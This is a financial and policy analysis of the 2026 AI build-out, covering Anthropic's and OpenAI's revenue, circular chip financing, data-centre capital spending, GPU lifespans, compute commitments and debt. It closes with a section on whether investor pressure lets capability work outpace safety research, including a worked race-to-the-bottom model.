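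American accounting rules allow either method, depending on the company's role in the sale. A company that controls a service before it reaches the customer counts the full price, and a company that only arranges the sale counts its own share. A comparison of the two labs should use the same method for both. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If those companies kept 20 percent of each sale, counting only Anthropic's share would reduce its annualized third-quarter revenue from $68 billion to about $61 billion. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* warned in June that Anthropic's figures were not directly comparable with those of most listed software companies.

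Annualized revenue assumes that customers will keep spending at the latest rate for a whole year, but people can mistake it for money already earned. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's annualized revenue reached $80 billion at the end of October, but the company had recorded only $33.2 billion of revenue in the first nine months of the year.

### Following $10 from a chip maker and back

Circular financing can make a supplier's sales look healthier than they are. Suppose a chip maker pays $10 for new shares in a lab, and the lab spends the $10 on chips that cost $3 to make. The chip maker reports revenue of $10 and a profit of $7. But the $10 it received is the same $10 it paid out, so in effect it has swapped chips that cost $3 to make for shares in the lab.

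If the lab uses the chips to sell $15 of services to hospitals and law firms, outside customers have covered the cost of the chips, and the chip maker's shares in the lab may be a good investment. If the lab finds no customers, the shares are worthless. The chip maker then has to write off $10 after reporting a profit of $7, so it has lost the $3 it spent on the chips.

The deal can do more damage by raising the chip maker's share price. If investors value the company at 20 times its profit, the $7 in profit would add $140 to its market value. If the higher price encouraged the chip maker to fund more customers, the resulting sales could raise its price again. Telecom equipment makers such as Lucent lent money to their customers during the internet boom and lost heavily when those customers failed.

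A lab that can pay for its compute from revenue depends less on its suppliers' money. Anthropic's $33.2 billion of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 would have more than covered the $18.8 billion it spent on compute and infrastructure. OpenAI's revenue covered just under half of its adjusted costs in the third quarter, leaving investors to fund the rest.

Some of that money goes to companies that own part of OpenAI, including Microsoft. Capefearadvisors reports that payments to Microsoft made up close to half of OpenAI's 2025 costs. Microsoft earned about $24 billion from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, according to Zitron's figures. If investors supplied half of that, they were the source of about a third of Microsoft's AI revenue.

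### Signed deals and announcements

In September 2025 Nvidia and OpenAI announced that Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems. They had signed only a letter of intent, and two months later Nvidia warned its shareholders that it might never reach a final agreement. In February 2026 OpenAI announced a $30 billion investment from Nvidia. A total of circular deals that included the original $100 billion would have overstated this one by $70 billion.

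Nvidia also agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which promised to buy $30 billion of Microsoft compute that runs on Nvidia chips. The two investments total at most $40 billion, or about 12 percent of Nvidia's annual revenue at the quarterly rate that Wang and Chen cite. These two stakes could explain only a small part of Nvidia's sales, though its full exposure is larger because it has invested in other customers too.

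Nvidia can also support a customer without investing in it. In September 2025 it agreed that until 2032 it would buy any computing capacity CoreWeave could not sell to others, under an order initially worth $6.3 billion. This guarantee makes it easier for CoreWeave to borrow, and Nvidia may never have to pay. But if demand for compute collapsed, Nvidia would have to pay while its chip sales were falling.

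Anthropic has committed to spend much more with Amazon than Amazon has agreed to invest in it. Smalera (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1* that Amazon is investing $5 billion, with up to $20 billion more tied to milestones, while Anthropic has committed more than $100 billion to Amazon's cloud business. Dina puts that commitment at $110 billion, so even the full $25 billion investment would cover less than a quarter of it. Anthropic has to get the rest from customers or other investors.

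### Final customers, start-ups and other AI companies

More than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 of revenue in the year to September 2026. Sacra reports that they supplied 74 percent of Anthropic's revenue, and about 40 million smaller customers the rest. According to Fried, half of the Fortune 500 pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year. Most of these companies earn their money outside AI, so their spending does not depend on AI investors.

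Payments from start-ups are harder to interpret. Anthropic's two largest customers each supplied 12 percent of its 2025 revenue, or about $550 million, according to *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026). The draft prospectus did not name them, but some investors have guessed that they were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, coding tools that offer models from several labs.

Suppose a coding start-up charges a programmer $20, pays a lab $30 to use its models and covers the $10 gap with money from a venture fund. The lab has earned $30, but a third of that revenue will disappear if the fund stops paying and the start-up can't raise its price. The start-up and the lab report combined revenue of $50, although the programmer paid only $20.

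Anthropic now depends less on its largest customers. No customer accounted for more than 10 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The five largest accounted for about 25 percent over that period and 21 percent in the third quarter.

Other AI companies pay Anthropic too, sometimes against its rules. Fried reports that 5 to 7 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers who were violating its policies or terms. Some outside experts think much of this was distillation, in which a company asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic would lose this revenue if it enforced its rules, but the distillation may be helping rivals catch up.

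Even if the five largest customers were funded entirely by venture capital and all the rule-breakers were other AI companies, roughly 70 percent of Anthropic's revenue would still come from other customers. The true share from final customers could be lower, since many of the smaller customers are also start-ups. But a company with this range of buyers is very different from one whose only real income comes from its investors.

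Chip makers are further from final customers. In the quarter that Wang and Chen cite, Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $75.2 billion, almost three times the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026. Much of it came from cloud companies that were building for future demand, although they also use chips for established businesses such as advertising. Their payments are real, but they don't show that customers outside the AI industry will eventually pay for the capacity.

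### Whether customers get their money's worth

Businesses can pay for a service without gaining from it, especially while they are still experimenting. In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Most of the firms used AI, but more than 80 percent reported no effect on their productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years.

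In a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 companies, 40 percent reported disappointing cost savings from AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Bain concluded that after companies invested in AI, "the value didn't arrive". Sam Altman of OpenAI called companies' worries about cost "the most fair criticism of AI so far".

Both surveys are better evidence than a lab's own success stories, but they appeared before most of 2026's improvements in AI models. They also rely on executives' impressions, and a company might gain better products or more sales without cutting its costs. Sacra mentions that PwC reportedly cut an insurance underwriting process from ten weeks to ten days. But PwC sells services built on Anthropic's models, and one example can't show what a typical customer gains.

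Most companies may spend too little on AI to notice an effect. The Fortune 500 companies that pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year spent less than 0.1 percent of their total expenses on it in the third quarter. For a company with $10 billion in quarterly expenses, that is less than $10 million. Such a company could afford to spend far more if AI proved useful, but it could also keep paying for years without checking closely whether AI was worth the money.

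Customer spending is more encouraging for the labs. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900 percent in September 2026, which means that customers from a year earlier were now spending about nine times as much as they had then. That is hard to explain if most of them had found the models useless, though it does not prove that they were making a profit on the extra spending.

But growth has slowed. Anthropic's revenue rose by $6.8 billion between the first and second quarters of 2026, but by only $5.4 billion between the second and third. According to Nolan, price cuts and discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. Without them, revenue would have risen by about $6.0 billion, still less than in the previous quarter. Mowshowitz attributed the slowdown partly to stronger competition and predicted that growth would pick up again. Sacra's estimate of annualized revenue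 rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion in October, which gives that forecast some support.

None of this is evidence that customers are cutting their overall spending on AI, although Landymore reports that some have set tighter limits or moved work to cheaper models. Others have switched labs. Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market, according to a Forbes report that Sacra cites. Such a switch can hurt Anthropic without reducing the AI industry's revenue.

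Customers could quickly make broader cuts in their spending. Usage charges made up 79 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and customers can reduce them by using the models less. At the end of September, signed contracts covered only $13.8 billion of revenue that Anthropic had yet to record, which is less than it sells in three months. Its own commitments to buy compute run for many years.

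### What real revenue does not settle

Anthropic had $17 billion of sales in a quarter, so its share price depends on more than the hope of resale. A buyer of the whole company who could never resell it would still own a business with millions of customers. OpenAI also has real customers, but without new money from investors it would have to cut its costs sharply or earn much more from its customers.

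Anthropic's share price could still be too high. At the offer price, investors valued the company at about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, although it made an operating loss that quarter. Revenue would have to grow about 27 percent a year for a decade to justify the first-day closing price.

Word of mouth can also exaggerate good news about a real business. The leading technology companies of 2000 had plenty of paying customers, but their shareholders lost money over the next ten years.

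## Whether revenue can repay the spending on data centres

Anthropic and OpenAI have real customers, but those customers may not pay enough to cover the cost of the data centres that serve them. Whether they do depends on how much companies are building, how long AI chips keep earning money, and who has promised to pay for the data centres.

### Spending, cash flow and borrowing

Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta exceeded $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84 percent from a year earlier. The four companies plan to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year. The top of that range was $745 billion in July, but Microsoft has since cut its plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering data-centre capacity.

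Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in, minus its capital spending. The figures below come from Fitzgerald, 王 (2026, *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*) and 鲍 (2026, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*). The companies define capital spending slightly differently.

| Company | Capital spending, third quarter | Free cash flow, third quarter | Capital spending planned for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $75.9 billion | −$33.5 billion | $220 billion |
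| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | +$18.6 billion | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion | $135–145 billion |

Amazon's operations brought in $168.3 billion in cash over the 12 months to September, 29 percent more than in the previous 12 months. But its free cash flow fell from $14.8 billion to −$42.4 billion because spending on property and equipment grew faster.

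Alphabet's capital spending came to 121 percent of the cash from its operations (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). It sold $28.7 billion of debt and $12.4 billion of shares, far more than it needed to cover the $9.1 billion shortfall. A $5.2 billion European fine accounted for more than half of that shortfall, so AI was not the only cause. Investors were still alarmed, and Alphabet's shares had their worst day since the company listed.

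A company pays for a data centre within a year or two and collects revenue from it for much longer, so negative free cash flow does not mean that the investment is failing. In the meantime, though, it makes the company depend on lenders and shareholders. 王 reports that the rating agency S&P expects six big builders, including Oracle and SpaceX, to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029.

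### What $100 billion of chips must earn

Suppose a cloud company buys $100 billion of chips and wants a return of 10 percent a year. If the chips last n years and earn the same amount each year, then they have to earn:

Yearly earnings = $100 billion × 0.10/(1 − 1.10⁻ⁿ)

For chips that last three years, the company needs to earn about $40 billion a year after running costs such as electricity and staff. At the end of the first year it needs to have recovered $110 billion, and it has earned $40.2 billion, which leaves $69.8 billion. That grows to $76.8 billion by the end of the second year, when another $40.2 billion in earnings reduces it to $36.6 billion. The third year's earnings cover the rest.

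| Chips last | Needed each year for a 10 percent return | Needed each year for a 15 percent return |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $40 billion | $44 billion |
| 4 years | $32 billion | $35 billion |
| 6 years | $23 billion | $26 billion |
| 9 years | $17 billion | $21 billion |

How long the chips last matters much more than the return investors want. But a chip's earnings usually fall as better chips appear. If they fall by 20 percent a year over a six-year life, the chips have to earn about $35 billion in their first year to make up for earning less than $12 billion in their last. The earnings needed at the start are therefore closer to those in the three-year case than a six-year life would suggest.

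The same arithmetic gives a rough test of the current build-out. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft plan to spend a combined $590 billion or so in 2026. Suppose 60 percent goes on chips and the rest on buildings and power connections that last 30 years. To return 10 percent, the investment has to earn about $106 billion a year if the chips last six years, or $167 billion if they last three.

Based on the growth rates 王 reports, the three companies' cloud businesses had about $39 billion more revenue in the third quarter than a year earlier, which is about $157 billion more over a full year. If running costs take a third of that, $105 billion is left. Growth on this scale would just about repay the spending if chips last six years, but fall well short if they last three.

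I don't put much weight on the exact match. Some of the new equipment is not yet running, so more revenue should follow, and some of it serves the companies' own products. Amazon's budget also includes robots and satellites. On the other hand, part of Google's cloud growth came from selling chips outright, and part of all three companies' growth came from labs that were spending investors' money.

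### How long AI chips last

When a company buys chips, it spreads their cost in its accounts over the years it expects to use them, which is called depreciation. Spreading the cost of $100 billion of chips over six years reduces profit by $16.7 billion a year, compared with $33.3 billion a year over three years. The choice of period changes reported profit but not the cash the company has spent.

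Most large cloud companies depreciate their servers over about six years. In 2025, Amazon shortened the period to five years for some of its servers, while Meta lengthened its own to five and a half. The investor Michael Burry, who was betting against AI shares, that year accused large technology companies of inflating their profits by choosing periods that were too long.

The chips seem to survive for longer than either side assumes. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, points out that Google retired its last P100 chips nine years after their launch and Microsoft retired the V100 after eight. Neither company did so because the chips had stopped working. At an American research centre, staff replaced only 0.36 percent of A100 chips and 0.82 percent of H100 chips a year. The often-quoted failure rate of 9 percent a year is based on a Meta training run with 16,384 H100 chips, but Zeoli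 objects that Meta counted interruptions, most of which a restart fixes.

The H100 rate is based on about two replacements among 608 chips in less than five months, so it could easily be off by a factor of two or three. Even then, few chips would wear out within six years. The retirement dates are weaker evidence about what chips earn, because a cloud company may keep a few old ones running for customers who don't want to rewrite their software.

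Whether an old chip still earns enough depends on rental prices. Zeoli thinks chips earn most of their money early, while cloud companies depreciate them by the same amount every year. If Zeoli is right, these companies' profits look too high while most of their chips are new, even if six years is the right lifespan.

### What rental prices show

According to *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026), Nvidia's H100 rented for $3.28 an hour on 7 September 2026 on Ornn, a platform for trading compute. That was up 22 percent in a month and about half the price of the newer B200, although by the three-year estimate the H100, launched in 2022, should be nearly worthless by now. Companies that couldn't get enough new chips had turned to old ones.

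Some CoreWeave customers have also signed contracts into 2029 for A100 chips, which date from 2020, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. This is the best evidence against a three-year life, because customers have agreed to pay for chips that will be nine years old. It doesn't show what share of all A100s will have such customers.

Rental prices in the autumn were less clear. In mid-October, renting an H100 cost $2.74 an hour according to one index of transactions, while the middle advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). The transactions are more informative because sellers can advertise any price. More recently, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus of Nvidia servers.

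Small changes in the rental price can greatly affect how long a chip takes to repay its cost. Suppose an H100 cost $40,000 to install, costs $5,000 a year to run, and is rented 80 percent of the time. At $3.28 an hour, it would repay its owner, with a 10 percent return, in about 2.6 years. At $2.74, it would take 3.5 years. At $1.50, it would take almost 14 years, by which time the chip would probably be scrap.

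In *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, Ornn Data (2026) argues that older chips will stay useful because customers want to run open models. It estimates that the cheapest suitable open model completes a task for about a fifth of what a comparable closed model costs. The argument is plausible, but if customers switch to open models to save money, the frontier labs will have less to spend on new chips. The switch would therefore help owners of old chips more than the build-out as a whole.

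Scarce electricity could lengthen or shorten the time that old chips stay in use. Some older buildings can't cool the latest chips, so their owners have no reason to remove the ones they have. In a building that can house old or new chips, an owner with limited power would want to replace the old ones with chips that do more computing per unit of electricity.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

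Cloud companies are willing to build partly because labs have signed compute commitments, which are contracts to pay for capacity in future years. Anthropic's September draft prospectus listed at least $518 billion of expected spending with six partners over about a decade, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. The company's amended filing of 2 November gave a total of $895.4 billion.

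The September figure covered six partners, while Rijo notes that the November figure covers all of Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases, including some it signed after September. Anthropic therefore did not add $377 billion of commitments in five weeks. Some of the money is also less certain than the rest. The table combines the September draft with the terms in the November filing, as *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) describes them.

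| Supplier | Amount | Period | How Anthropic could pay less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | It owes the minimum even if it uses less |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | It can cancel only if Amazon seriously breaks the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | It can cancel capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver |
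| Broadcom-related chip leases | $161.2 billion (September) | Not given | It can cancel only after a default |
| xAI | Up to $84.5 billion (September) | Until 2029 | It can cancel most of it with 90 days' notice |

In the September draft, about 80 percent of the $518 billion was for commitments that Anthropic could not cancel or would owe whether or not it used the capacity. The xAI deal and a supply agreement with AMD worth more than $20 billion made up the rest. If demand fell short, Anthropic could drop most of the xAI capacity within months, but would have to keep paying Google and Amazon into the 2030s.

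EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that a further amendment on 10 November raised the total to $900.9 billion and gave a timetable. The last column shows each amount divided evenly over its period.

| Period | Due | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
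| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | $30 billion |

Anthropic can afford the first year. It had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and has since raised another $119.5 billion through its listing and private placement. Paying will be harder from 2028 to 2030. Compute and infrastructure cost 58 cents of each dollar of revenue in the third quarter of 2026. To pay $117 billion a year and keep that proportion, Anthropic would need about $202 billion in yearly revenue, three times its current rate.

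The middle of that period is May 2029, so revenue would have to grow by almost 50 percent a year until then. Growth of 27 percent a year would justify Anthropic's first-day share price, but its revenue in the spring of 2029 would then be only about $131 billion, and compute would take 89 percent of it. The compute contracts therefore require faster growth over the next few years than the share price does.

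Anthropic's customers have made few such promises. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that, to get more of them, Anthropic has been offering discounts to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments. This makes its income safer but lowers the price it gets for each unit of work.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company plans for a low-growth outcome that it expects to beat about nine times in ten. This is reassuring if the company still plans this way, but it signed its current Google and Amazon deals in March and April 2026, after he made the remark. The remark also does not show how much growth the company now regards as low.

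### How much revenue the whole build-out needs

Estimates for the whole industry are much larger and much less certain. The consultancy Bain, for example, estimates that the AI market will reach $6 trillion by 2031, equal to about 5 percent of current annual world output.

A short calculation gives a similar number. In 2025 Bain reasoned that cloud companies can sustain capital spending of about a quarter of their revenue, so $500 billion of spending a year needs $2 trillion of revenue. At the same ratio, the $1.6 trillion of spending that Goldman Sachs forecasts for 2031 would need $6.4 trillion of revenue that year. The result is sensitive to both the ratio and the forecast.

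| Capital spending in 2031 | Share of revenue that companies can spend on it | Revenue needed |
|---|---|---|
| $1.6 trillion | 25 percent | $6.4 trillion |
| $1.6 trillion | 35 percent | $4.6 trillion |
| $1.6 trillion | 15 percent | $10.7 trillion |
| $1.0 trillion | 25 percent | $4.0 trillion |

The 25 percent rule comes from ordinary cloud computing, and AI may need more equipment for each dollar of sales. A payback calculation avoids the rule. It assumes that AI-related spending grows steadily from $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion in 2031, with 60 percent going on chips that last six years. Companies would then have spent about $6.9 trillion by the end of 2031. For a 10 percent return, everything they had built would have to earn $1.2 trillion a year after running costs.

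If running costs take a third of the money that customers pay for compute, those payments have to reach about $1.9 trillion. Labs and application companies also have staff and other costs. If they all spend 58 cents of each dollar on compute, as Anthropic does, final customers have to pay them about $3.2 trillion. This is half of Bain's figure, but about 30 times the combined annualized revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026.

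A shorter chip life barely changes this total, which is about $3.4 trillion if chips last three years. The companies spend the same amount either way, but with three-year chips only the last three years' purchases are still running in 2031, so the companies have to earn much more from each working chip. That would make compute expensive, and customers might buy less of it.

All of these numbers leave out some of the gains from AI. Meta, for example, uses AI to sell more advertising, but nobody records the extra income as AI revenue. More importantly, the companies have not yet spent most of the $6.9 trillion. If revenue falls behind, they can build less, and the revenue they need will fall too. A shortfall against a 2031 target would then hurt chip makers first, because their sales depend on the building of new data centres.

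Signed contracts limit how quickly companies could stop building data centres. Alphabet's latest quarterly filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments, some of which run past 2031 (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). Amazon has $165 billion of leases that have not started.

### How debt changes the danger

Suppose a chip-rental firm buys $100 of chips, expecting them to earn $23 a year for six years. Demand is weaker than expected, and the chips earn only $18 a year. If shareholders paid for all the chips, their return is about 2 percent a year instead of 10, but the firm survives.

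Now suppose the firm borrowed $80 of the $100 at 9 percent interest, repayable in five equal annual instalments. It owes $20.60 a year and has only $18. The same disappointment makes the firm default, and the lenders may stop funding other firms that own similar chips.

To protect themselves, CoreWeave's lenders assume that its chips lose a sixth of their original value each year and are worth nothing after six years, according to *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). The loan agreements of CoreWeave, IREN and Nscale also restrict them from selling the chips, which keeps the collateral in place but means a firm in trouble can't raise cash by selling equipment. In practice, the lenders depend on the customer's contract and, once it ends, on the price of an hour of compute.

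A loan can also come due before the equipment has paid for itself. If the firm pays only interest for three years and then owes the full $80, it will need a new loan. The chips will by then be worth $50 on the lenders' schedule. If no lender will advance more than that, the firm will be $30 short, even if every chip is working and has a customer. Refinancing dates therefore matter as much as the total debt, and many loans coming due in the same bad year would be worse than the same loans spread over a decade.

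Leases create a similar problem. Some of Anthropic's power agreements run for 20 years, about four times as long as its chip leases (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). A site could have 15 years of electricity to pay for after its first chip leases end.

Much of the borrowing does not appear as debt in the accounts of the company that uses the chips. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment, but by June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun. Other companies borrow to buy the assets, and lenders fund the purchases because Anthropic has promised to pay rent.

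In one arrangement, the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone sought about $36 billion of debt for a separate company that would buy Google-designed chips and lease them to Anthropic. Smalera reported in June that Broadcom would support part of the chips' value at the end of the lease, though the deal had not publicly closed at that point. If Anthropic stopped paying, the lenders would own chips when few people wanted them, and Broadcom could owe money while its own sales were falling.

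Anthropic can also put off some of its rent. Broadcom-related notes worth $42 billion cover chip rent, and their 9 percent interest is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). At that rate, each $10 of unpaid rent grows to $15.40 in five years. Deferring rent helps a company while its revenue is growing quickly, but the added debt hurts it if growth stops.

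### Today's borrowers and the telecom companies of 2000

Many of the telecom companies that went bankrupt after 2000 had little income except from the networks they were still building. Global Crossing, for example, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with about $12 billion of debt. Amazon's operations bring in that much cash roughly every 26 days. If AI demand collapsed, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta could build less and keep earning money from retail, advertising and software, so their lenders would probably lose little even if their shareholders lost a great deal.

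The chip-rental firms look more like the telecom companies. They have borrowed heavily against equipment that ages much faster than fibre, and some depend on a few customers. Microsoft supplied 67 percent of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025. By the first half of 2026 the largest customer's share had fallen to 40 percent, which is safer, but CoreWeave could still lose much of its revenue if that customer built its own capacity.

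Frontier labs are harder to classify. Anthropic has more cash than most telecom builders ever had, but its commitments are more than 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. OpenAI is in a weaker position because it still relies on investors to cover its losses. Strong borrowers also depend on these weaker ones. Sean calculates that Anthropic's minimum payments make up about 19 percent of the $578 billion that Amazon's cloud customers have agreed to spend. Amazon could survive losing that money, but it would have built too many data centres.

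### What a shortage today can show about 2028

The builders reply that they can't install chips fast enough to meet demand. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October that the company installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that "customers are gobbling it up" (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). He expects Amazon's cloud revenue to grow by 40 percent in each of the next two years and to pass $1 trillion a year within five to ten years.

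Two years of 40 percent growth would raise that revenue from $184 billion to about $361 billion. To reach $1 trillion in ten years, it would then have to grow by about 14 percent a year, which seems possible for a business that is already growing by 39 percent. To reach $1 trillion in five years, it would have to keep growing by 40 percent for three more years. Jassy has better data than outsiders, but he also has to defend a $220 billion budget to shareholders just after the company's free cash flow turned negative.

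Full data centres are good evidence that Amazon did not build too much in 2024 and 2025, but they don't rule out a surplus by 2028. Suppose customers want 120 units of compute and the industry has 100, so every chip is busy and customers are waiting. If capacity then grows by 50 percent a year and demand by 25 percent, after two years the industry has 225 units and customers want 187.5. Demand has grown throughout, but a sixth of the chips are now idle and rental prices are falling.

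A shortage can also make demand look larger than it is. Customers who fear a long wait may order from two suppliers and cancel one order later, or reserve capacity before they need it. If compute became plentiful, some of these orders would disappear, though lower prices would also attract customers who can't afford compute now.

Contracts that run to 2028 and beyond are better evidence of demand than a waiting list, because the customer loses money if it has overestimated its needs. Microsoft's business customers have agreed to spend $677 billion, 73 percent more than a year ago. But when the customer is an AI lab, the contract mostly reflects the lab's forecast of demand, and it is worth only what the lab will be able to pay.

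## Whether high valuations push AI capabilities ahead of safety work

Frontier labs need to grow fast to pay for the compute they have promised to buy, and they grow mainly by building better models. Critics fear that labs will therefore improve their models faster than anyone can make them safe. They argue that high valuations help labs raise capital to buy compute, which labs use mainly for capability work, the research and engineering that make AI systems able to do more. As a result, they say, safety work falls behind, meaning the research, testing and security to stop AI from causing serious harm.

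*The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that labs face pressure to keep releasing better models to justify their valuations. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes an "outright race to win market share and attract investor cash". Dario Amodei of Anthropic agrees in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can spur "a race to the bottom". But a lab would have commercial reasons to hurry even if its valuation were low, because customers can leave for a better model.

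### Whether investors pay for the compute

In 2025 Anthropic's revenue covered 36 percent of its operating costs, so investors paid for much of its compute. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that its spending on compute and infrastructure then quadrupled within a year, to $5.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026. By then Anthropic was making an operating profit, so its customers were covering the cost.

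OpenAI fits the critics' argument better, because investors still pay for about half of its costs.

A high valuation can still help a lab that covers its costs. Anthropic raised $119.5 billion in November, well above the $70.7 billion that its compute commitments require by September 2027. Suppliers are probably also more willing to sign long contracts with a company that could sell shares if its revenue fell short.

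### What labs use their compute for

A lab can use its compute to serve customers, to improve its models or to make them safer. Gan collects several estimates of how the two leading labs have divided their spending on compute.

| Lab and period | Share of compute spending | What the share covers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about 75% | Research and development |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about 50% | Research and development |
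| Anthropic, 2025 | about 60% | Research and development |
| Anthropic, 2025 | at least 62% | Everything except paying customers |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least 73% | Everything except paying customers |

The last two rows, from Anthropic's registration statement, include use of the models by free users and by the company itself, so research alone took a smaller share. All five figures include some safety work. Even so, each lab uses a large part of its compute to develop models rather than to sell access to them.

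The changes over time don't closely follow investor funding. OpenAI's research share seems to have fallen even though the company still depends on investors, but the two estimates come from different analysts. At Anthropic, the share that did not serve paying customers rose as revenue was replacing investors' money.

Anthropic says that demand for its compute has historically exceeded its capacity and that it is "first and foremost a research lab". Gan infers that the company values using compute for research more than the revenue from selling it. Investors' money makes it easier to keep compute for research, but in 2026 Anthropic paid for this mostly with money from customers.

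### How to tell whether safety work is behind

Suppose a lab's total compute grows from 100 units to 300, and the compute it uses for safety grows from 5 units to 12. Safety's share has fallen from 5 to 4 percent, but the lab is doing more than twice as much safety work. Whether safety has fallen behind depends on how much more dangerous the new models are, which can't be determined from any measure of compute.

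The best published figure for safety's share of research compute covers one week at one lab. Safety work took about 6 percent of Anthropic's research compute from 13 to 20 July 2026, and research done by AI took about 12 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). In September 2026 Anthropic released *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes regular reporting on how labs allocate compute, how well they oversee AI agents, and how much AI research is done by AI.

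If research took all of the 73 percent in the table, safety's 6 percent would be a little over 4 percent of Anthropic's total compute. The figure would be lower if free users took much of that 73 percent. Anthropic based the estimate on best-effort labels, and a single week of data can't show whether safety's share has fallen as the company's valuation has risen. Some safety work also needs people more than compute.

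Six percent is well below what some researchers want. Gan notes that Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured so far, over four years, to controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Because the pledge covered only compute already secured, its share of the total would shrink as OpenAI acquired more. If a lab pledges 20 of its 100 units of compute and its total then doubles every year, those 20 units are only 2.5 percent of the total after three years. OpenAI dissolved the team leading this work in 2024.

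There is less evidence about staff. Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work in the months before December 2026 and is moving more than 100 others, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). To calculate the share of staff doing this work, an outsider would need to know how many people did each kind of work before and after the move. Safety budgets are also hard to measure, because a lab can count the same engineer's salary as spending on security, product quality or safety.

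Testing time is easier to understand, but labs don't report it in a standard way. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to check a new model, whereas a tester of GPT-4 said they had been given six months. The difference is worrying, but the evidence for it is a few people's accounts of two releases. Testers may also have worked faster by 2025 because they had better tools.

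Governments have not filled these gaps. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, six AI and chip companies promised to monitor their models and let independent auditors assess their controls. Gan points out that the accord does not specify an amount of compute for safety research.

### Why rivals might trade safety for speed

In *Racing to the precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race in which teams can go faster by being less careful. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) sets out the basic rules. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is:

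Score = c − s

The team with the highest score builds transformative AI first, and its s is the chance that it avoids a disaster. A disaster is worth zero to every team. In the original model, a team values its own safe victory at 1 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures how much the team minds losing.

Suppose there are two teams, the leader's capability is 0.3 higher, and e is 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.7, the follower could win by choosing just under 0.4. Winning that way would be worth almost 0.4 to the follower, compared with 0.35 for losing (a 70 percent chance of a rival's victory that it values at 0.5). The follower would therefore lower its safety level and win.

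If the leader chooses 0.6 instead, the follower has to go below 0.3 to win, and losing is also worth 0.3, so it gains nothing by overtaking. The leader can't choose a higher level without losing the race. When both teams know each other's capabilities, the result is:

Leader's safety = lead/e, up to a maximum of 1

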